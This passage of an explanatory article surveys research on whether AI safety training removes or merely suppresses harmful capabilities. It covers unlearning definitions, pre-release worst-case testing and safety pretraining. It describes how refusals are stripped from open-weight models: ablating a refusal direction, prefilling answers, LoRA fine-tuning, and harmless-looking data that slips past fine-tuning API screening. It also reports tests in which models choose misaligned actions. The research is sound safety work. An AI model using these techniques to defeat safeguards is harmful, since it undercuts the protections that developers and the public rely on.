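# Removing harmful capabilities from AI models, and whether safety training only suppresses them

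## What it means for a model to lack a harmful capability

Capability removal is the attempt to build a language model that cannot do some dangerous thing, such as giving competent help with a biological weapon. More commonly, developers leave a model able to give such help and train it to refuse. A user who gets a refusal cannot tell the two approaches apart, but the difference shows when someone else has a copy of the model and trains it further, since a little more training can undo the refusals and expose the remaining ability. Researchers have proposed several ways to make a model that lacks the ability, but they disagree about which ones work, partly because they disagree about what "lacks" means.

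### How a model comes by its capabilities

A language model is a neural network: layers of simple computing units, joined by connections of different strengths. The strengths are numbers, the model's weights (or parameters), and a large model has billions of them. Nobody sets them by hand. Developers give the network a stretch of text, measure how badly it predicts what comes next (this measure is the loss), and calculate how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The calculation yields the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and a gradient update moves all the weights a small step the other way:

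θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the weights taken together, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the size of the step.

Pretraining is the first long run of such updates. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. It produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then prepares the base model for use, partly through fine-tuning and partly through reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data, such as sample answers to imitate, while reinforcement learning rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers usually teach refusal during post-training. Fine-tuning uses the same gradient updates as pretraining, so anyone who has the weights can continue training the model on different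 data for a different purpose.

The problem therefore depends largely on who has the weights. Many companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and let users send and receive text through an interface (an API). The company can then filter that text, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can open a closed model later but cannot reverse the release. It also can't monitor how people use the released model, and a single version with its safeguards removed can spread to many users. They add that the largest open models take so much computing power and expertise to run and retrain that, at the frontier, the danger lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Even so, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global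 AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the safeguards on released models as relatively easy to remove.

### Suppression, removal and relearning resistance

A model's capabilities are what it can do when someone tries hard to get it to, and its tendencies are what it is inclined to do given those capabilities. Refusing is a tendency, so a model that refuses a harmful request may still be fully capable of carrying it out.

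Under *suppression*, the capability stays in the weights but does not appear in ordinary use. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, give a harmless example. They trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse geography questions, and both refused all 159 in the test, including one asking for the capital of Canada. The researchers then had a much smaller model suggest answers, such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa, and asked the refusing models whether each one was correct, yes or no. When the list included the right answer, the refusing models scored it highest 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model. This method was useless for extracting answers, because the small model's most frequent suggestion was right about as often, but the result is still good evidence that the knowledge had survived the training.

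*Removal* further requires that the model be no closer to having the capability than a comparable model that never learned it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring abilities between models, instead separates latent capabilities, which can be brought out by prompting or by altering the model's internal activity, from absent ones, which need training. This distinction counts too many capabilities as absent. In another experiment, Proud and Fram cut a model's success at writing working Perl programs by more than half, then recovered at least half of the loss by fine-tuning on eight examples. Eight examples are too few to teach Perl to a model that never learned it, so the skill had not been removed, even if no prompt could have recovered it.

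*Relearning resistance*, also called tamper resistance, is the amount of data and computation it takes to give a model the capability, whether or not it ever had it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define a recovery time for one attack at a time. Fix the attacker's data, the weights open to change, the training algorithm and the step size. The recovery time T is then the smallest number of updates t that brings the expected loss on the attacker's data down to some threshold c:

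T(θ) = min { t : E[L(θ_t)] ≤ c }

Against a whole family of attacks, a defence is worth only its recovery time under the fastest.

Removing a capability does not necessarily make it hard to relearn, as Rosati and colleagues show with a small construction. The last step of their model multiplies a list of features of the input by a matrix of weights W and adds a constant. If W is set to zero, the output is the same for every input, so no method of reading it can recover anything about the right answer. But the features are still in place, and they determine how the output responds to a change in W. In a special case, one update restores the lost behaviour. The capability may have been in the features all along, but harmless training can also produce such features, and a model that had them without ever having learned the task would learn it just as fast.

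Resistance to learning a capability also matters when a model never had it. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with a model that had not been trained on a set of facts about 20 fictitious authors. They applied four existing unlearning methods in advance, using other facts about the same authors, and then fine-tuned the model on the target facts. The score for reproducing the answers rose from 0.032 to 0.257 under one method and from 0.112 to 0.326 under another, so a low score before fine-tuning did not prevent the model from learning.

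The word "unlearnable" is confusing here because it has two meanings. It can mean "can be unlearned", which for a capability means that developers can remove it from a finished model. It can also mean "cannot be learned", in which case later training cannot add the capability. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) uses the second meaning to describe personal data with noise added so that networks gain nothing from training on it. Knowing whether a capability can be removed doesn't tell us whether later training can add it, so it is clearer to avoid the word.

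### Three models that refuse alike

Suppose an inspector asks three models the same 1,000 questions about a hazardous subject, and every model refuses every question. She then fine-tunes each one on material about the subject until it answers competently, and counts how many training examples that takes.

| Model | History | Refusals | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muted | Learned the subject in pretraining, then learned to refuse | 1,000 of 1,000 | 20 |
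| Blank | Never met the subject, learned to refuse | 1,000 of 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Hardened | Never met the subject, learned to refuse, then had training designed to slow later learning | 1,000 of 1,000 | 200,000 |

Muted still has the capability, which is only suppressed. Blank lacks it, and takes as long to teach as any similar model that never encountered the subject. Hardened also lacks it, but takes ten times as long to teach as Blank. All three refuse in the same way, so the inspector cannot tell them apart by their refusals. Better questions might reveal Muted's knowledge, as the yes-or-no questions did with the geography models. If they fail, she does not know whether the knowledge is gone or whether she asked badly. No question could distinguish Blank from Hardened, because neither has any knowledge to reveal and they differ only in how they respond to training.

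Li and colleagues prove that last point with a network small enough to work through by hand. Its output on the forbidden question is the product of two weights, w and u. An output of 0 means ignorance, and 1 means the full answer. Two models both have w = 0, so both output 0, but u is 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second. An attacker trains each model to reduce the loss ½(wu − 1)². The gradient with respect to w is (wu − 1)u, which equals −u when w = 0, so one update with learning rate η moves w from 0 to ηu and the output from 0 to ηu². The output therefore rises by η in the first model and by only 0.01η in the second, even though both gave the same output at release.

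The inspector also needs to know how many examples a never-trained model would need to learn the subject, because 20,000 is only high or low compared with that number. If any general-purpose model could learn the subject from 50 examples, Blank would still be a perfect case of removal, but the removal would not delay anyone for long.

### Removal as equivalence to retraining

The older of the two main standards for removal comes from data protection. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces it to around 2016, when technical experts and policymakers began to ask how a company could honour the European "right to be forgotten" once it had trained a model on a person's data. Throwing the model away seemed excessive, and retraining it without that person's data was expensive. Researchers looked for cheaper procedures with the same result as retraining,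 and this field became known as machine unlearning.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, set out the formal definition. Let D be the training data, F the part to forget (the forget set), and R everything else. Training involves chance, so training on R gives a probability distribution over possible models; write Θ_R for a model drawn from it. An unlearning procedure takes a model trained on all of D and returns an altered model, Θ′. Unlearning is exact if Θ′ has the same distribution as Θ_R. It is approximate if the distance between the two distributions, by some stated measure, is no more than a tolerance τ. A common version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a result can reveal about any one person's data. It requires, for every set S of possible models,

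Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] + δ

and the same with Θ′ and Θ_R exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, the distributions coincide.

Exact unlearning would settle the inspector's problem. It would produce the same distribution of weights as retraining without the unwanted data, so any attack would have the same distribution of outcomes on both models, including recovery times. Approximate unlearning gives a weaker guarantee, and its strength depends on how the distance between the models is measured. Yoon and colleagues allow a comparison of either weights or behaviour, but the two-weight network shows that models can behave identically and still relearn at very different speeds. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, surveyed the literature up to mid-2026, chiefly methods that work through gradient updates, and found no family of methods that achieves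 equivalence to retraining.

A further difficulty with dangerous capabilities is that the definition concerns training data rather than abilities. A developer can remove a particular paper on virus design from the training set, but Bogen and colleagues observe that a model may piece together how to synthesise a toxic molecule from many sources. A model retrained without the forget set might therefore keep the dangerous ability, in which case a perfectly unlearned model would keep it too. The definition also requires the model to lose any useful skill that it learned only from the forget set.

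### The dispute over the term "machine unlearning"

In a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, Yoon and colleagues argue that "machine unlearning" should refer only to making a model equivalent to one retrained without a precisely specified set of data, called the forget set. They say that teaching a model to refuse, lowering the probability of certain answers and scrambling its internal response to a topic may all be worth doing, but are different tasks and need different names.

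Yoon and colleagues object mainly to the evidence offered for unlearning. Researchers say they will remove the influence of training data, but then measure whether the model fails to give the reference answer, and count lower scores as better. A model retrained without the data to be forgotten would still get some of those answers partly right, so a model that refuses every question scores better than the retrained model while resembling it less. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who has trained a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and must now unlearn it. The model passes the usual test if it declines the questions in that dataset, but the influence remains if it still solves new problems with the skill it gained there. On the same grounds, they say that WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons,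 measures suppression of a capability rather than unlearning.

Some people object that a model which reliably does not answer is good enough, because exposure is the harm. Yoon and colleagues agree when the only aim is to control outputs, but disagree when the result has to survive further training. Others object that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model just to have a reference. Yoon and colleagues reply that a paper can name a proxy, such as a checkpoint saved before the forget set was introduced, or claim less. They also accept qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" as a reasonable compromise, provided each is tied to its own baseline.

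Bogen and colleagues had already described the same broadening of the word "unlearning". They use it for both the targeted removal of information from a model and the targeted suppression of outputs, but insist that these are separate goals. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) also uses the word broadly, and concludes that unlearning shows promise for removing data but has basic limits as a way of controlling capabilities.

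Yoon and colleagues are right that a refusal score cannot support a claim that a capability has been removed. But they have probably lost the argument over the word "unlearning". Researchers now use it for almost any attempt to make a trained language model lose chosen knowledge, so readers have to check each time what guarantee comes with it.

### Removal as a matter of cost

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a statement of Google DeepMind's approach from April 2025, propose a standard that needs no forget set. A capability is completely gone, on their account, when restoring it costs about as much as creating it in a model that never developed it. One can write this as a ratio, the cost of restoring over the cost of creating. Muted scores 20 over 20,000, or 0.001, and Blank scores 1. (Shah and colleagues discuss all this under the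 name "capability suppression", which for them covers everything from a slight obstacle to complete removal.)

The standard applies to the ability itself, regardless of where the model learned it, and a model can meet it to different degrees. Shah and colleagues note that making the ability harder to restore already reduces risk, particularly for closed models, where an attacker has to steal the weights or use whatever fine-tuning the company sells. This also fits Proud and Fram's point about open models, that anyone with enough computing power can train a model from scratch, so changes to the weights can make recovery harder but not impossible. Shah and colleagues called it contested whether any published unlearning method truly removes knowledge.

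Both quantities in the ratio are hard to measure. The effort needed to create a capability depends on which model without training in the subject is used for comparison, because a more able model generally learns a new subject faster. The effort needed to restore the capability is measured by the most efficient attack anyone has tried, and a better attack may need less.

A model can also appear to have lost a capability when it has only become harder to fine-tune. Rosati and colleagues compared two published models of 6.9 billion parameters, one of which was pretrained on data with most of the hazardous biology filtered out. When fine-tuned on questions from WMDP, the unfiltered model typically reached 60% accuracy on the training questions after 125 updates and the filtered model after 150. The researchers then rescaled some of the unfiltered model's weights and rescaled the weights paired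 with them in the opposite direction, so that the changes cancelled and every output stayed the same. The rescaled model took 225 updates, so by that measure its hazardous knowledge seemed more thoroughly removed than the filtered model's, although it had lost none. Anyone who noticed the rescaling could reverse it in a single pass over the weights, without training. Judging removal fairly by the effort needed to recover a capability therefore requires comparing the easiest attack on each model, even if the attacks differ.

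## Why safety added after pretraining can be taken off

Most chat models that refuse dangerous requests, like Muted, learned the subject in pretraining and learned to refuse afterwards. Researchers have found that the changes refusal training makes inside such models are mostly small, and that anyone with the weights can reverse them while leaving the rest of the model nearly intact.

### How developers teach a model to refuse

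Refusal training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each one with a refusal, and train the model to predict the refusal one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). They also include ordinary requests paired with helpful answers so the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

Preference optimization comes next. The developers now supply two answers to each request, one better and one worse, and training makes the better one relatively more likely. A common version is direct preference optimization (DPO). For a harmful request x, a refusal y⁺ and a harmful answer y⁻, it computes a margin:

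m = β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ]

Here π(y|x) is the current model's probability of answer y, π₀(y|x) is the probability before this stage, and β is a positive constant. The loss is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m). It falls as the refusal becomes more probable relative to the harmful answer.

Training can reduce this loss without erasing any knowledge. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

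π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

Suppose the harmful answer opens with "Sure", and training cuts the probability of that opening from 0.9 to 0.0009. The whole answer becomes a thousand times less likely, even if the conditional probability of every later word is unchanged. This drop also increases the margin m, which weakens the training signal because the gradient is proportional to 1 − σ(m), which is 0.5 when m = 0 and less than 0.01 when m = 5. Once the opening words have produced a large margin, training does little to change the rest of the answer.

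### The first few words of an answer

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) studied open models, mainly from the Llama 2 and Gemma families, and found that safety training mostly affected the first few tokens of a response. If a response began without a refusal, the model tended to continue much as it would have before the training.

The weakness persists in current models. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that this open-weight model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when they asked directly, and with up to 99.4% when they wrote the start of its answer.

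How deep the effect goes depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a staged version, measuring how strongly each suppressed successive tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Across three models, total suppression was about three times larger with the staged method. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged method, so standard DPO had some effect on later tokens too. The staged models also resisted attacks better when the attacker supplied the opening of the answer. These measurements show how unlikely the unsafe text became, but not whether the models could still write it.

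The model's recognition of harm, unlike its refusals, does not fade after the first words of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted, partway through an answer, the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and examined the model's internal state at that point. A simple linear test on that state could tell harmful answers from harmless ones, and it worked better the longer the answer had run. The states at the answer's own words gave a much weaker signal. It seems that the model still recognizes the harm after the opening, but that this no longer leads it to refuse. A company that runs its own model could use the signal to stop a harmful answer midway, but someone running a downloaded copy can leave the check out.

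### A direction for refusal

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. One can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, in which a concept often corresponds to a direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations over each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

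r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

They repeated this at different layers and token positions and kept the difference that best controlled refusal on other instructions. To test it, they removed the part of each activation x that lay along the direction. With r̂ for r scaled to length 1,

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

In two dimensions, if the refusal direction is horizontal, removing it changes the point (3, 4) to (0, 4). The vertical part, which might represent the subject of the request, stays the same.

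The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but they refused far fewer when the direction was removed. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. A Gemma model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues also showed that a one-time edit to the weights is mathematically equivalent to removing the direction each time the model runs. The edit needs no gradient training and no examples of harmful answers. On 159 harmful requests, it raised Qwen 7B's compliance rate from 7.0% to 79.2%.

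The edit was less effective on Llama 2 7B when the model ran with its default system prompt, a set of standing instructions that included safety rules. The edited model complied with 22.6% of harmful requests with the prompt and 79.9% without it. Whoever runs a downloaded model decides whether to include the prompt.

Later work has corrected the claim that refusal is a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two corrections from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions, any of which could control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing, which explains how a model can detect that a request is harmful and still comply. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed.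 Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Yet steering along any of the 11 directions produced the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of features common to all the refusals, with other features shaping the style of each kind.

So the mechanism is more complicated than Arditi and colleagues thought, but refusal has remained easy to separate from ability. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted refusal directions again in two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. In December 2026, *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents*, by Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues, tested the intervention on four families of open-weight models working as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. On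 AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, the unaltered models refused between 29% and 85% of the time, and the altered ones between 0% and 3%. One altered model, gpt-oss-120b, completed 73% of the harmful tasks. The altered models largely kept their general knowledge, their accuracy in using tools and their knowledge of hazardous procedures. Three of the four families also still resisted malicious instructions hidden in material that the agent reads, so that protection seems to depend on something other than the refusal direction.

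### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights that matter for refusals but not for general usefulness, and found that they make up a small fraction of the model's weights. Someone can therefore disable them to remove refusals while keeping most of the model's usefulness. Freezing these weights during later training would not guarantee that refusals survive, because training could still stop the model refusing by changing other weights.

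Research on fine-tuning in general also gives reason to expect abilities to outlast it. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain and colleagues trained small networks on simple rule-based tasks and then fine-tuned them on new ones. In one setting, accuracy on the original task fell from 99.9% to 9.1% after 10,000 updates, while accuracy on the new task reached 100%. Jain and colleagues found that the original ability was still largely intact beneath a thin change made by fine-tuning, and that further training could quickly revive it. A toy network is weak evidence about a large language model, but Proud and Fram's Perl experiment followed the same pattern, with eight examples restoring much of a suppressed skill.

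### Losing refusals through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can remove refusals without any knowledge of how the model represents them. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, up to 70 billion parameters. Their method trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, which reduces memory use enough that even the largest model can fit on a single data-centre chip. The fine-tuning largely eliminated refusals on benchmarks that included 520 harmful requests, and the models kept their general abilities.

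Few people need to remove an open-weight model's guardrails themselves, because they can download a version without them. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts thousands of these versions of advanced models, under labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated".

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data, such as customer-service answers, can also weaken its refusals by accident. The data don't reward refusing, so training does nothing to preserve refusals as the weights change. Training also teaches the model to begin every answer by helping, and whether it refuses depends on how the answer begins. Suppose the probability of opening with a refusal is σ(s), where σ is the logistic function and s is the score for refusing minus the score for helping. At s = 4, the model refuses 98% of the time. If fine-tuning on harmless answers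 lowers s by 5 for every request, including harmful ones, the rate drops to 27%.

Two findings support this explanation. Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning loss that keeps the probabilities of the first tokens close to their original values, because protecting those tokens should make refusals harder to remove. Researchers have also had the original model write the beginning of each answer, which blocked some attacks that use harmless data. Fine-tuning seems to damage safety more when the new data resemble the original safety training data.

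Some developers train models so that their refusals survive further fine-tuning, and others try to remove the hazardous knowledge itself. Neither method is reliable yet, so a company about to publish a model's weights has to assess what the model could do if it never refused.

### Assessing a release as if the refusals were gone

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested what an attacker could do by retraining the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that developers had usually judged open models by how often the released version refused, even though a determined attacker would modify it. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain a model of this class but could not build one from scratch. They then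 took the attacker's role and retrained the model using OpenAI's own training methods.

They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and scores on general benchmarks held up. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in cybersecurity.

On a set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the approximate expert baseline of 20%. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. Compared with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse, it scored only one point higher on one internal biology test and lower on the rest. In external tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored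 three to five points above the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

The retraining did little to improve cybersecurity performance. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking challenges, but its gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. On simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general faults such as poor use of time and tools.

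According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level in either field. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. The case for release therefore rested on what the model could not do even after retraining.

That case depends on how strong the simulated attack was. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their specialist training data were limited and their software tools basic, and that further pretraining on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have added more capability. They also did not retrain the rival open models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. They expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, at which point a developer would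 need a new way to release them safely.

Thinking Machines Lab took a similar approach with Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that it released in July 2026. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports scores of 98.6% on StrongREJECT, a test of refusing harmful requests, and 78.0% on a harder adversarial test. But the company also built "refusal-suppressed variants" to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes an assessment that combined internal tests, a fine-tuning study of worst-case capabilities and testing by four outside organisations, including FAR.AI, which tested for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber capabilities.

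Thinking Machines Lab concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports the same conclusion for a smaller version. The company advises developers who build on either model to add their own filters, because both models sometimes comply with harmful requests phrased as role-play or indirect questions. Neither model's card gives scores for the refusal-suppressed variants, so outsiders can't tell from the cards how close the models came to a dangerous level.

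Both companies relied heavily on comparing their models with those already available. If each new model may be slightly more dangerous than the best existing one, the small increases can add up to a level of risk that nobody would have accepted in a single release. Wallace and colleagues give this warning and say that developers should consider absolute risk too. Thinking Machines Lab calls it "important but not sufficient" that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities, and says that it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

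### When the developer keeps the weights

Refusals that are easy to remove can still be useful. A user who can only send text to a company's server cannot edit the model's activations or weights, so an attack that takes minutes on a downloaded model may be impossible. The company also has filters and monitoring. Hadley (2026), director of Tech Against Terrorism, points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that the company can update the model too. Even with an open-weight model, refusals deter people who use the released version and would not look for an altered copy.

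This defence of removable safety assumes that outsiders can neither train the model nor obtain its weights. Companies that sell fine-tuning break the first assumption, even if the weights never leave their servers. They can screen customers' training data, but Davies, Winsor and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute showed in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (2025) that attackers can teach harmful behaviour with data that look harmless. Their method evaded detection on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The second assumption fails if someone steals the weights, since the thief can then do anything the owner of a downloaded model can. A hosted model is also exposed to the weakness in Kimi K3.1 Pro if the service lets users write the start of the model's answers.

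A company may also give up control in stages. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced the model on 5 November 2026, and the company planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. In the meantime, customers could fine-tune the model through the company's service, where the company could cut off their access.

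## Whether good conduct can be built in during pretraining

Because refusals taught after pretraining are so easy to remove, some researchers have tried to teach good conduct during pretraining. They hypothesize that values and habits learned in pretraining are harder to undo than those added later. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) calls one version of this the "Outer Onion Hypothesis", which holds that post-training can peel off problems near the surface of a model's behaviour, but not those at its core. If this is right, bad habits learned from web text should also be hard to remove.

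The hypothesis concerns tendencies, not capabilities.

### Marking good and bad text

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reported an early test. The models had 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The researchers used an automatic scorer to rate every sentence for toxicity, then put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model trained on all the text in the usual way and so learned which kind of writing follows each marker. To get clean output, the researchers started each generation with the "good" marker.

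The average toxicity score of the model's writing was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after standard pretraining. The researchers also tested other methods, including discarding the worst documents, and repeated the comparison for leaks of personal information and badly formatted code. Across the three tasks, the markers gave the best overall balance between clean output and general ability.

Korbak and colleagues then pretrained models conventionally and introduced the markers only in fine-tuning, on 330 million or 1.6 billion tokens. These models stayed much more toxic than the one trained with markers from the start. However, that model was also trained on at least twice as much marked text, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of starting early from that of more marked text. The method also teaches the model what follows the "bad" marker, and anyone with the weights can choose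 which marker to use.

### Rewriting harmful text

Maini and colleagues worked with a model of 1.7 billion parameters and changed the training text itself. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). A language model rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3 in an educational style that kept the facts and explained the harm. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. Pages scoring 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and says why. The researchers also turned these dialogues into articles on ethics. They scored 600 billion tokens and generated more than 100 billion tokens of rewritten text.

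The researchers also inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe passages, amounting to 5% of each passage's length, so that the model learned to predict the tag near harmful material. To generate safer text, the software keeps several possible continuations, checks how likely the tag is to come next in each, and drops the half where it is most likely.

Before any post-training, the conventional model complied with 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained model with 11%. After ordinary safety fine-tuning, both rates were close to zero, so a test at that stage would have shown no benefit from safety pretraining. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The conventional model's rate rose to 38.8%, while the safety-pretrained model's was 8.4%.

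Training only on the safest pages raised the rate after the mathematics fine-tuning from 38.8% to 43.8%, but every other ingredient helped lower it. Adding the rewritten pages brought the rate down to 33.6%, adding the refusals to 25.1%, and adding the ethics articles to 20.0%. The tags and the special way of generating text account for the remaining drop. Someone running a downloaded copy can generate text in the ordinary way, so 20% is a better guide to the protection the weights themselves provide.

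*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) objects that repeating such pretraining for every new model would be prohibitively expensive and might weaken general ability, though Maini and colleagues found no loss on standard benchmarks. The paper proposes using distillation instead to transfer the 1.7-billion-parameter model's safety to other models.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

Text about AI might matter especially, because a chat model plays the part of an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. They wrote 4,174 questions that each give an AI a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own goals.

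For 2,671 of the questions, drawn from articles about AI safety, the researchers generated news stories, research papers, fiction and other documents about AIs in similar situations. In one set the AI behaves well, and in the other it behaves badly. Each set made up about 1% of the training data for the models that used it. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

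| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All the models then went through the same post-training, with about 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, while the model trained on good examples did so on 9%. Tice and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on 728 million tokens of harmless question-answering and programming data, and misalignment stayed about the same.

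Other results fit the hypothesis less well. After post-training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI was less misaligned than the ordinary one, so the documents' harmful effect did not last. Post-training also erased most of the differences that pretraining had made on personality tests. The questions used to measure misalignment are also easy. Each has two options, one of them plainly wrong, and GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time. A model can learn which answer an AI is supposed to give without being disposed to act that way in a long task with real tools, and models of this size are too weak to test on such tasks.

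### Early or late in pretraining

If what a model learns early lasts longest, safety data should work best when it is included from the start. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using the data from *Safety Pretraining* and another 1.7-billion-parameter model. They trained on safe text and introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and ethics articles after 0%, 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens. A fourth model trained only on safe text.

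With ordinary text generation, the models were safest when safety data was introduced after 20% or 60% of pretraining. After fine-tuning on mathematics, 20% was best. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four before post-training. Starting at 0% worked best only with the tag-based method of generating text, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the tag goes with. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can learn from safety data, but they did not test that explanation. The models that started earlier also saw more safety data, but this can't be the whole explanation, because more safety data did not consistently make a model safer.

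Tice and colleagues found that the data can be added even later. They took a finished base model and trained it on one billion more tokens, half of them from documents about well-behaved AI. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had such documents throughout pretraining and saw about ten times as many. Developers can therefore treat an existing model without pretraining it again. "Built in from the start" is also a poor description of this method, because a short final stage on a narrow set of documents is much like fine-tuning.

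The cleanest evidence that timing matters comes from a study of skills, *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave small models a fixed amount of text about music, varied how much of it came in pretraining rather than post-training, and then fine-tuned the models on chemistry. Models that saw more of the music text in pretraining were worse at predicting such text right after post-training, but better after the chemistry fine-tuning. Dividing the text between the two stages gave the best compromise. In another experiment, post-training continued until the models stopped improving. The models then did about equally well on music, whatever their pretraining, and differences appeared only after the chemistry fine-tuning.

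Feng and colleagues found the same advantage for instruction-following, which is more like a habit than musical knowledge is. But they measured accidental forgetting, where a model loses a skill while training on unrelated data. An attacker would instead choose data meant to undo the habit.

### Elasticity

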